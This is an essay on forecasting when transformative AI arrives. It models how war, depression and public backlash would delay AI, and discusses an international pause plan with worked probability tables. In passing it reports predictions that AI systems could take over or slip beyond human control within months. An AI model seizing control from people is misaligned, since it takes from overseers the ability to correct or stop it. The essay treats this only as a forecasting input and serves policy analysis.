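The most detailed design for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, which presents its recommendation as a story. Without government action, companies in the story build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything while being faster and cheaper) in 2030. Under the plan, the United States and China hold it back until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told reporters that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

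Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments would check on each other:

1. They take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
2. They trace the chips that already exist, through customer records and the electricity that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries can see what the machines are doing.
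4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it at the same time for everyone.

AI development stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and systems at that level spend the following years working to make superintelligence safe.

The plan has an end date because its designers don't expect the agreement to last. They cite the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades but lapsed this year, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. A government that secretly kept 1.5% of its chips could probably use them to reach a decisive lead after a little more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make inspections ineffective within a few decades. Alexander adds that a longer delay leaves more time for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which AI might help to prevent. These reasons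 favour a pause of a decade or two over one of fifty years.

The designers also plan for the deal's collapse. Each government would be able to destroy the data centres built under the deal, so that the two sides would not end up racing with far more computing power than before. This is meant to limit fast progress after a pause, which would shorten the delay.

The plan in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence by ten years but transformative AI by only about five. Kokotajlo says that by 2035 in the story, AI systems are as good as top professionals in basically every field, and governments are trying to hold economic growth down to one doubling a year. Without the plan, companies would have reached that level around 2029 or 2030, shortly before superintelligence. A forecast of transformative AI should therefore use the five-year delay, not the ten years implied by the title.

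According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people behind the plan put the chance of it, or something similar, at between 5% and 20%. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised that estimate from 15% to 18% and lowered the chance of no slowdown at all from 30% to 20%. Alexander is more hopeful, and gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. Alexander thinks this could provide 20 to 50 more years, although the world might not need them all. All of these people want a slowdown and work or write in its favour, so a forecaster should lower their estimates somewhat.

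### Estimates for a backlash

Alexander's 40% covers the years until about 2044, judging by the medians given with it, which is about 3% a year. Kokotajlo's 18% is about 5% a year if the deal has to come by 2030, as it does in the story, or 2% if it can come at any time in the next ten years. Both hope for a deal, which may have raised their estimates, so 2% a year is a fair rate for an international agreement that slows development for at least a year.

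National restrictions of the same severity need their own rate, and the evidence for it is poor. Polls and this year's incidents are reasons for a higher rate. The rate is lower while Trump is in office, and every halt in 2026 ended within weeks, which is another reason for a lower rate. A rate of 3% a year seems reasonable. That brings the total setback rate for a backlash to about 5% a year, with a range of 2% to 10%. At 5%, the chance that such a setback begins within ten years, if AI has not arrived, is about 40%.

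A disaster should change these numbers at once. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before AI is beyond control, an AI-related disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks did. After such an event, a forecaster could easily double or triple the rate for a few years. If a depression or a war caused the backlash, its effects should be counted under those setbacks and not again here.

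National restrictions would probably delay AI by six months to four years, depending on how many chips rival countries had. An international agreement might last two years, like the Iran deal, or thirty, like the START treaties, with a middle value of about six. Assuming two in five backlashes lead to an agreement, the combined delay ranges from six months to fifteen years, with a middle estimate of two years.

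The chance of a delay of twenty years or more is about 8%, assuming that one agreement in five would hold for that long. This is higher than the chance of an equally long delay from a lost chip supply or a funding collapse. The agreement would have to cover every capable country, so even lasting public anger in one country would not be enough. It would also need inspectors who could keep up as the computing power needed for training fell, and successive governments that all preferred to wait.

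The chance that a backlash stops AI permanently is about 1%, with a cut-off date of 2200. That corresponds to one in forty international agreements becoming a permanent ban.

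## Adding setbacks to the date distribution

Setbacks move probability from earlier dates to later ones. The amount depends on how often a setback begins before AI arrives, which is simple to calculate by hand if the arrival rate is constant.

A forecaster should first check that the baseline leaves out setbacks, to avoid counting them twice. Published forecasts are not always clear about this. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that their documentation had implied that their forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, while some of them had assumed that nothing would slow development. Their forecasts now assume that development proceeds at full technical speed, so a forecaster who uses them has to add the setbacks.

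The calculation uses the baseline arrival rate of 10% a year, starting at the end of 2026. It also includes a setback rate of 2% a year, made up of 1% for war and 0.5% each for depression and backlash. The first setback prevents AI from arriving for twenty years, and later setbacks are not counted.

These inputs are illustrative and harsh. The estimates for war, funding collapse and backlash imply a combined chance of about 0.8% a year that a delay of twenty years or more begins, and most setbacks are far shorter. This section starts with long delays because they show the mechanism most clearly.

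### Working out the new distribution

1. **Find the chance that a setback comes before AI.** In any short period, AI is five times as likely to arrive as a setback is to begin. Whenever one of them finally happens, the chance that it is the setback is therefore one in six, or 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10) = 16.7%.
2. **Add up the arrivals that no setback delays.** Either event ends the wait, so the chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−0.12*t*). AI comes first in 83.3% of cases, and the chance that it has arrived undelayed by year *t* is 0.833 × (1 − e^(−0.12*t*)). For the first twenty years this is the whole answer.
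3. **Add the delayed arrivals.** A setback that begins in year *s* holds AI back until year *s* + 20, after which the arrival rate is 10% again. Adding up all the possible starting dates gives 0.167 + 0.833e^(−0.12*u*) − e^(−0.1*u*), where *u* is the number of years since the end of 2046.

For the end of 2056, step 2 gives 81% and step 3 adds 5%, for a total of 86%. The last column of the table leaves out step 3, as if every setback stopped AI permanently.

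| | Baseline | With setbacks | With setbacks counted as "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived by the end of 2036 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 2046 | 86% | 76% | 76% |
| 2056 | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| 2076 | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| 2100 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 83% |
| Median | 6.9 years | 7.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 90th percentile | 23 years | 35 years | none |

The median moves by only eight months, from late 2033 to the summer of 2034, because in most cases AI has arrived before any setback begins. The 90th percentile moves by almost twelve years, from the start of 2050 to 2061. The gap between the baseline and the corrected curve is widest in 2049, at 11 percentage points, and then closes as AI arrives in the delayed cases.

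If the chance of a setback is 2% a year, the chance that one begins within ten years and before AI arrives is 11.6%. It would be 18% if nothing else could happen first, but AI often arrives before the setback, so a forecaster who uses 18% will expect too many setbacks.

Two checks catch most errors in a spreadsheet version. The corrected curve should approach 100%, and the average arrival time should rise by the chance that a setback happens before AI arrives, multiplied by the length of the delay. Here the increase is one-sixth of 20 years, which raises the average from 10 years to 13.3.

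### The mistake of putting the delays in the never-mass

Leaving out step 3 treats the whole 16.7% as the probability that AI never arrives. The curve then levels off at 83%, so it has no 90th percentile.

The mistake changes nothing in the first twenty years. Both versions give 58% by 2036, 76% by 2046 and a median of 7.6 years, so it could go unnoticed in a forecast that gives only a median and a figure for 2040. By 2100 the two versions differ by more than 16 points, and all of that difference comes from cases where AI arrives late.

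### Faster and slower arrival

The arrival rate determines how long AI is exposed to setbacks. If it doubles, AI spends about half as long at risk.

| Arrival rate | Chance a setback comes first | Median without setbacks | Median with setbacks | 90th percentile without | 90th percentile with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 9% | 3.5 years | 3.6 years | 12 years | 21 years |
| 10% a year | 17% | 6.9 years | 7.6 years | 23 years | 35 years |
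| 5% a year | 29% | 13.9 years | 17.2 years | 46 years | 61 years |

If AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, only one case in eleven has a setback, but the 90th percentile of the time until arrival nearly doubles. Almost all arrivals without a setback happen within twenty years, so the last tenth of the distribution is mostly cases with a setback.

The row for 20% deserves more weight than it did a year ago. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. A forecaster whose median is two years away is using a rate of about 35% a year, which puts the chance of a setback coming before AI at between 5% and 6%. But Mowshowitz also warns against plans that fail if AI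 takes longer than expected, and setbacks matter more the longer it takes.

If the delay is longer than the median, its length affects only the tail. With delays of ten, twenty and forty years, the 90th percentile is 28, 35 and 53 years, while the median stays at 7.6 years.

### Setbacks that slow AI without stopping it

Few events would make AI's arrival impossible, since installed chips keep running in a war and researchers keep working through a slump. A more realistic setback lowers the arrival rate for a while. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, for example, slower growth in computing power slows AI's progress without ending it.

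If progress runs at half speed for twenty years, the arrival rate in that period is 5% a year instead of 10%. The chance of arrival is then 61% by 2036, 83% by 2046, 92% by 2056 and 99% by 2076. The median is 7.2 years and the 90th percentile is about 27 years, compared with 35 for a complete halt. The 90th percentile is 29 years if progress runs at a third of normal speed, which is Kokotajlo's guess for how fast researchers would progress with a tenth of their computing power.

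Some setbacks also take time to have an effect. Max Harms, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, first expected supply problems around Taiwan to slow AI almost immediately, then accepted a correction that the disruption would lag. A one-year lag gives AI an extra year to arrive, and at an arrival rate of 10% a year, it does so in nearly a tenth of cases. This lowers the chance that a setback takes effect before AI arrives from 16.7% to 15.1%. At an arrival rate of 20%, the chance falls from 9.1% to 7.4%.

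### Using the estimated rates

The estimated rates for war, funding collapse and backlash are 4%, 4% and 5% a year, which add up to 13%. The middle delays are three years for war and two for each of the others, an average of 2.3. With these inputs, a setback is more likely than not to begin before AI arrives, and a second may well follow, so counting only the first would leave out too much of the delay.

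Repeated setbacks are easy to handle if one cannot begin during another. In each year of normal progress, the expected delay from setbacks is 13% of 2.3 years, or 0.3 years. The baseline average of ten years of progress therefore becomes an average of thirteen calendar years.

| Setbacks included | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| Twenty-year halts at 2% a year | 7.6 years | 35 years |
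| Twenty-year halts at 0.8% a year | 7.2 years | 29 years |
| Delays of 2.3 years at 13% a year, repeating | 8.9 years | 30 years |
| Delays of 2.3 years at 12.2% and of 20 years at 0.8%, repeating | 9.1 years | 35 years |

The last row is closest to the estimates. Its 90th percentile matches the illustration's, partly by coincidence, but its median is a year and a half later. Short setbacks are common enough to move the median, which rare long ones hardly change. The table uses a single middle value for most delays, so it understates how much they vary, and it does not yet allow for catching up.

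Most published forecasts do not have a constant arrival rate. For any of them, a forecaster can calculate the chance that a setback would have begun by each date. With a setback rate of 2% a year, that chance after *x* years is 1 − e^(−0.02*x*). The forecaster moves that share of the date's probability twenty years later and leaves the rest where it is. If the setback rate varies from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates up to that date replaces 0.02*x*. With a constant arrival rate, this method gives the same answer as the three steps.

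Scott Alexander's forecast of 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 is a convenient test because the doubts Alexander gives for the late part do not include wars or depressions. Setbacks move about 1% of the probability before the end of 2027, 9% of the probability for 2028–34, and 24% of the probability for 2035–45 to later dates. This lowers the 50% for 2034 to 48% and the 75% for 2045 to 67%. All of the moved probability lands after 2045, because a twenty-year delay cannot end before the end of 2046.

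### Overlapping setbacks

A war over Taiwan would probably cause a depression, which could turn voters against AI. Treating these as separate events can overstate both the rate of setbacks and the delay they cause.

Counting one chain of events twice makes the total rate too high. Suppose half the depressions in the illustration were consequences of the war. The total rate would then be 1.75% a year instead of 2%, and the chance that a setback comes first would fall from 16.7% to 14.9%. The estimated rates include a funding collapse caused by war only in the rate for war.

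Adding the delays from separate setbacks overstates the total when the setbacks overlap. If a war would delay AI by three years and a funding collapse by two, the total is five years only if the collapse begins after AI has recovered from the war. If the collapse comes while the war has left hardly any chips to buy, a shortage of money to buy them adds little delay. The total is then close to three years, unless investors stay away after the chip plants reopen.

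The size of this error depends on how often setbacks overlap. If setbacks begin at a rate of 13% a year and each causes a 2.3-year delay, the average total delay is three years when a setback that begins during another adds nothing, and 4.3 years when every setback adds its full length.

Overlapping setbacks can also cause a longer delay than the longest of them would alone, because one may slow the recovery from another. Companies short of money would take longer to replace lost chip plants. A slump would also stop the research workforce from growing, which is one way to cope with a chip shortage. If the workforce slows down as much as computing power does, progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model again slows in proportion to computing power. A five-year loss of chip production would then cause a delay of about 4.7 years, rather than the 2.4 years that applies if half of progress needs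 no new chips.

When delays overlap, a reasonable rule is to start with the longest one and add time only for a specific reason, such as slower rebuilding. A second setback sometimes shortens the delay. For example, a government at war might drop restrictions on training that a frightened public had demanded a year earlier.

### Catching up after a pause

A halt can delay AI by much less than its own length if research tools keep improving during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) calculates this effect for a pause in AI development.

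The paper models the period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed this period lasts eighteen months. Computing power doubles every six months however the laboratory uses it, and research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used, so the extra computing power doubles research speed every year. Better models also speed up research by a factor of ten over the whole period.

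Suppose the laboratory stops capability research for twelve months at the start. It resumes with four times as much computing power as when it stopped, so it works twice as fast at every stage as it would have without the pause. The next small advance comes a year late, but the laboratory recovers some of the lost time at each later stage, and the last milestone arrives only 5.2 months late.

If AI would have taken *T* years to arrive without a pause, a pause of *p* years changes the arrival time to log₂(2^*T* + 2^*p* − 1) years. This follows because reaching a milestone takes a fixed amount of accumulated research effort, and each year supplies twice as much effort as the year before. For *T* = 1.5 and *p* = 1, the result is 1.94 years, which is 5.2 months later than without the pause.

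A later pause leaves less time to catch up. By the same reasoning, a twelve-month pause that begins ten months into the period delays the last milestone by about eight and a half months.

| Pause at the start | Delay if AI was 1.5 years away | Delay if AI was 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4 years | less than 0.1 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20 years | 18.5 years | 15 years |

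Catching up can save at most the time AI still needed when the pause began, because AI cannot arrive before the pause ends. Catching up therefore matters a lot for short pauses but little for a twenty-year halt.

The table's last column also shows where the formula stops being believable. To make up four of the five lost years, computing power would have to keep doubling every six months for six years, growing about four-thousandfold. Nobody would pay for that if the law forbade its most valuable use. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given and lists this assumption among the paper's limitations. If growth stops, the laboratory has no extra computing power to help it catch up, and a five-year pause causes a five-year delay.

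How much lost time companies could recover after a setback depends on what it interrupts. A war over Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips, so there would be almost no catching up. After a funding collapse, companies would still buy some chips, and better ones each year, so they could recover part of the lost time. They could recover the most after a backlash that restricts training but lets them go on serving customers and building data centres.

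The same growth helps a country that breaks an agreement to pause. In Gan's model of such an agreement, a rival initially needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader, but only 5.7 months once the pause has lasted two years.

A forecaster can allow for catching up by shortening the delay or by raising the arrival rate after the setback ends. In the twenty-year illustration, doubling the arrival rate to 20% after each halt brings the 90th percentile forward from 35 years to 31. The adjustment should apply only to setbacks during which computing power keeps growing.

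### Whether shocks slow AI more than they speed it up

The calculation so far includes only setbacks, but a breakthrough in chip design or a government crash programme could make AI arrive sooner. In an April 2025 commentary on the scenario *AI 2027*, Harms argued that such events cannot speed AI up as much as others can slow it down. A scenario built from the most plausible next step at each stage leaves out disruptions because each is unlikely, even though some will happen. Harms thought this explained why the most likely date for losing control to AI was the end of 2027 while the median was around 2030 or 2031.

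Setbacks can move the date further than speed-ups can, partly because something seven years away can come at most seven years early but can come fifty years late. The most powerful speed-up imaginable would produce AI immediately. If such events happened at 2% a year, they would raise the arrival rate from 10% to 12% a year, lowering the median from 6.9 years to 5.8 and the 90th percentile from 23 years to 19. Twenty-year halts at the same rate would raise the 90th percentile by three times as much as these speed-ups would lower it.

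At the median, however, the instant breakthroughs have the larger effect, bringing it forward by 1.2 years, while the halts push it back by only 0.7. Harms's claim is therefore right about the tail, but whether surprises as a whole make the median later depends on how often each kind happens.

AI progress seems to have beaten recent forecasts more often than it has fallen short of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Todd, who sits on a forecasting panel, had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did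 so in April.

The largest error came from a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and Todd found they were only a little too optimistic.

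This is good evidence about forecasters' habits but weak evidence about shocks. The errors came mostly from underestimating a trend, because Todd and others did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. No chip war or depression happened in those eighteen months. Setbacks that each have a 4% chance of starting in a given year will usually be absent from such a short record, however much damage they would do.

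The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Kokotajlo's median then moved about two years earlier, in two steps. The one revision towards later dates was the largest, but it came from a change in the model, which now assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. Because no outside event caused it, it supports Harms less than it seems to.

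*AI 2027* itself gives a mixed result. Harms predicted that people would look back on it as too fast, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland had earlier moved his median for superhuman coding from the model's December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But by November the whole group expected a stronger milestone in 2027, which reversed the apparent lesson that the forecast had needed the extra delay.

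A forecaster should therefore include speed-ups as well as setbacks. Suppose events that permanently double the arrival rate occur at about 3% a year, and the twenty-year halts at 2%. If only the first event counts, whichever kind it is, the two roughly cancel at the median, which returns to 6.9 years. The 90th percentile is still about 30 years, compared with 23 in the baseline, because faster progress in some cases does not shorten the halts in others.

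## How far a setback raises the chance that AI never comes

A setback that delays AI by twenty years makes it slightly more likely that AI never arrives. A longer wait gives unrelated events, such as an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, more time to end development for good. A few setbacks also become permanent, for instance when governments keep renewing a temporary ban. One setback can cause another, which lengthens the wait further. A forecaster who adds setbacks should therefore raise the probability that AI never arrives, but only by about a percentage point.

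### The cost of a longer wait

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) separates two kinds of danger. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, while transition risk is the one-off danger of launching a superintelligent system. Only state risk adds to the chance that AI never comes, because a catastrophe caused by transformative AI happens after it has arrived.

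Suppose state risk ends AI development permanently at a rate of 0.1% a year, whatever else is happening. Without setbacks, the chance that this happens before AI arrives is 0.001/(0.10 + 0.001), or 1.0%. The steps below add the first twenty-year halt, which starts at a rate of 2% a year, and ignore any later halts.

1. **A permanent stop comes before AI and before any setback.** The three rates add up to 12.1% a year, so the chance is 0.001/0.121 = 0.8%.
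2. **A setback comes first.** The chance is 0.02/0.121 = 16.5%.
3. **AI never arrives after that setback.** The chance of a permanent stop during the halt is 1 − e^(−0.001 × 20) = 2.0%. If the world gets through it, development resumes and the original 1.0% applies again. Together these give 2.0% + 98.0% × 1.0% = 3.0%.
4. **Combine them.** The never-mass is 0.8% + 16.5% × 3.0% = 1.3%.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. When the chance that AI never comes is small, it is roughly the yearly rate of permanent stops multiplied by the average wait. Setbacks raise the average wait from 10 years to 13.3, so at a rate of 0.1% a year the chance rises from about 1% to about 1.3%. By the same rule, a setback that was certain to delay AI by five years would add about half a percentage point.

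### Whether 0.1% a year is a reasonable rate

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. By this he means extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. The table's figure for engineered pandemics comes from Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, and most of the others come from a forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

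| Danger, excluding AI | Ord's chance per century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human making, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sum | about 9% |

Spread evenly over a hundred years, 9% is about 0.09% a year. The match with 0.1% is not very reassuring, because nearly 60% of the sum comes from the two vaguest rows. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3% a year. According to the forum post, even that range is surprisingly narrow. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thinks the danger from nuclear war has since risen and the danger from climate change has fallen,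 but both rows are so small that the sum barely changes.

Ord's definition does not quite fit the forecaster's question either. A lasting dystopia might well have transformative AI, so some of Ord's 9% should not count. But Ord leaves out collapses that humanity would eventually recover from, and a forecaster with a cut-off date of 2200 has to count most of these as cases where AI never comes. In *Update on civilizational collapse research*, Ladish (2020) gave several collapse scenarios more than a 1% chance each over the next hundred years. If recoverable collapses added five points to Ord's nine, the rate would be 0.15% a year.

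Other forecasters disagree by much more than a factor of three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists in these dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculated the yearly extinction risk implied by each group's answers, and the specialists' figure was 143 times the superforecasters'. The paper favors the superforecasters' estimate. If they are right, extinction adds almost nothing to the chance that AI never comes, and nearly all of that chance comes from collapses and from setbacks that become permanent.

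The rate of existential disasters may also rise during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects existential risk to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear, and notes that a pause would leave people exposed to misuse of existing AI. More advanced AI might have helped prevent some of these disasters.

If the chance of a permanent stop is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the chance that AI never comes is 9.1% without setbacks and 11.6% with them, so setbacks add 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.3. But 1% a year means a 63% chance of a permanent stop within a century, seven times Ord's total for everything except AI. That rate is hard to defend over the long run, though it might hold for a few years during a world war.

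### Setbacks that turn permanent

If one setback in twenty never ends, the 3.0% in the third step becomes 5% + 95% × 3.0% = 7.8%, and the chance that AI never comes becomes 0.8% + 16.5% × 7.8% = 2.1%. A forecaster who counts every setback as a permanent stop uses 100% in that step instead of 7.8%, and gets (0.02 + 0.001)/0.121, or about 17%, which is eight times as high.

The chance that AI never comes is [*p* + 0.02 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *L*)]/(0.12 + *p*). Here *p* is the yearly rate at which other causes permanently stop AI, and *q* is the share of setbacks that turn permanent. *L* is the chance that another cause permanently stops AI during or after a temporary halt, and equals 1 − e^(−20*p*) × 0.10/(0.10 + *p*).

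| Setbacks | Never-mass if other causes stop AI at 0.1% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Twenty-year halts, none permanent | 1.3% | 11.6% |
| One in twenty permanent | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| One in five permanent | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| Half permanent | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| All permanent | 17.4% | 23.1% |

A one-in-twenty chance that a war over Taiwan would permanently prevent AI looks too high, because the war would have to become a nuclear war that ruined industry everywhere. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) reports forecasts that put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if China attacked Taiwan and failed to take control, and to 2% if it succeeded.

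Cancian and Heginbotham ran an invasion of Taiwan 15 times for *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, and three of the games ended in a nuclear holocaust. China's players used nuclear weapons in seven, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*. The pressure to use them was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Communist Party's rule seemed to be at stake. Cancian and Heginbotham designed the games to study how nuclear weapons come into use, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a real invasion would end in nuclear holocaust.

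Experts disagree about whether a nuclear war could be kept small. The Heritage Foundation (2026) concluded from an exercise that both sides would feel strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region but could stop short of a large-scale exchange. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes workshops in which about two-thirds of the answers implied that, after the first nuclear use, a war would be more likely to stop than to go on to each higher level. But for one crisis involving China, participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

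Even the wargames' rate of one in five would give less than a one in twenty chance that a Taiwan war permanently stops AI. The invented split used earlier for nuclear war counts 15% of large wars as permanent stops before 2200. With that split, 3% of Taiwan wars would be permanent stops at the wargames' rate, and 0.3% would be at the 2% forecast.

Estimates for great-power wars in general are also below one in twenty. Clare, in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, gave a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 and a 0.1% to 1% chance of one that causes extinction. This implies that between one in 350 and one in 35 such wars would cause extinction, not counting wars that destroy industry but leave survivors. *Can a war cause human extinction?* extrapolates from past war deaths and gets a yearly extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion.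 Clare objected that a third of the records come from before 1900, when a world war was hardly possible. Clare's range is more useful, because records of past wars are a poor guide to the effects of weapons that were used in only one of them.

A worldwide ban is more likely than a war to stop AI permanently. Bostrom fears a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" and suggests how this might happen without anyone choosing it. Each time the date for resuming arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. If they are never very old or very ill, they may always have a personal reason to wait. Something similar happened in Germany in 2011, when the government ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023.

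Germany's decision to give up nuclear power did not stop other countries from building reactors, and Bostrom expects competition to end most pauses on AI too. A government moratorium can last longer than a company's pause, especially if it grew out of a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. The chance that AI never comes is highest under a strictly enforced international ban, because no competitor is left to end the pause.

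The estimates for backlash already allow for this. They assume that one international agreement in five lasts twenty years or more and that one in forty becomes permanent, so about one in eight of those that last twenty years never ends. One in twenty is therefore a fair average for the chance that a twenty-year halt of any kind becomes permanent, though it is too high for wars and too low for worldwide bans.

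Most setbacks are much shorter than twenty years and have much less than a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If 0.5% of chip-destroying wars, 0.25% of funding collapses and 1% of backlashes become permanent, the combined rate of permanent setbacks is 4% × 0.5% + 4% × 0.25% + 5% × 1%, or 0.08% a year, compared with 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, in the illustration. With the estimated delays included as well, the average wait is about fourteen years and the chance that AI never comes is 2.2%, almost the same as the illustration's 2.1%.

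### When one setback causes another

Hu and colleagues cite projections that a war over Taiwan would cost the world more than $10 trillion, about a tenth of its yearly output and more than the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis combined. A depression could easily follow. A ban on AI could also lead to other setbacks. Bostrom warns that a pause might cause a recession, after which people would see the world as a fight over limited resources and conflict would increase.

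A second setback that only lengthens the wait adds little to the chance that AI never comes. Suppose that half of the twenty-year halts led straight to another twenty-year halt. If no setback became permanent, the chance would rise from 1.3% to 1.5%.

A first setback matters more if it makes a permanent stop more likely. 80,000 Hours reports Ord's view that great-power wars effectively add more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of the added risk must come from other things such wars lead to, including biological weapons and perhaps reckless AI development. If the rate of permanent stops were 0.1% in normal times and 1% during every halt, the chance that AI never comes would be 4.0%. This is probably too pessimistic, since most depressions and bans would not be that dangerous.

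### Whether a long delay could outlast the conditions for AI

The best argument for a much higher probability that AI never comes is that a few decades may be enough to lose whatever made AI likely. After a twenty-year halt, many of today's researchers would have retired, and few students would have trained to replace them. Reactor construction in the United States never regained its old scale after its 33-year gap. Rodriguez, writing about the collapse of civilisation, expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died.

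A promising period can also end and not resume. In the eleventh century, China under the Song dynasty had movable type, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Some historians think it was close to an industrial revolution. The growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the dynasty fell, and industrialisation came about five hundred years later, in Britain. Rodriguez describes a long-running dispute over whether Britain's success depended on a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. The AI boom may also have depended on luck, including graphics chips designed for video games and a few companies with enormous profits to invest.

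Losing that combination would probably lower the arrival rate without taking it to zero. Suppose every twenty-year halt permanently cut the rate from 10% a year to 1%. AI would still arrive before 2200 in about three-quarters of those cases, and the probability of "never" would be about 5%. That probability would reach 9% only if half of all twenty-year halts ended AI development forever.

But knowledge of AI is now much more widespread than the skills of Song China were, and a surviving open model can explain how to train another one. Many countries have data centres, and several have chip plants. Even if most lost interest, only one would need to start again. This argument is weaker for hardware, because today's chips would have worn out after twenty years and the country that started again would need a working chip industry.

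Knowledge alone is not enough to restart a technology, though. Britain and France flew the supersonic airliner Concorde until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since, although engineers in several countries know how to build a supersonic airliner. Concorde never earned back its development cost, and governments had no pressing reason to pay for another. AI has paying customers and military uses, so the motive to resume should be stronger. A forecaster who doubts that this motive would last through a twenty-year halt could assume that one halt in five is permanent, which puts the chance that AI never comes at 4.5%.

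## Where published forecasts confuse late with never

Most people who need a date for AI's arrival adjust a published forecast. If they misunderstand what its number covers, they carry the mistake into their own forecast. The misunderstanding usually comes from the wording, such as a deadline that readers forget or an assumption that the forecasters did not state.

### Missing a deadline is different from never arriving

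Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a 2023 contest held by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

The 0.4% is the product of ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Five concern technology and industry, such as a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms and a 16% chance that running them costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. Those five multiply to 1.1%. The other five are the chances that social and political events do not delay AI past the deadline, and they reduce the 1.1% to 0.4%.

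| Chance that AI is not derailed by | Deadline 2043 | Deadline 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| Any of the five | 38% | 72% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AI beyond that year, which gives a 30% chance that war derails AI. For depression, they started from one event in 200 years, or about a 10% chance over twenty years, and assumed that half of depressions would delay AI enough to matter, which gives 5%. They also assigned 5% each to natural and engineered pandemics. Their figures for regulation and for AI itself are guesses. The AI figure covers the possibility that early, expensive AI systems make people cautious enough to slow down.

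The table implies a 62% chance of derailment by 2043 but only 28% by 2100. If we count only war, depression and regulation, the chance is 53% by 2043 and 21% by 2100.

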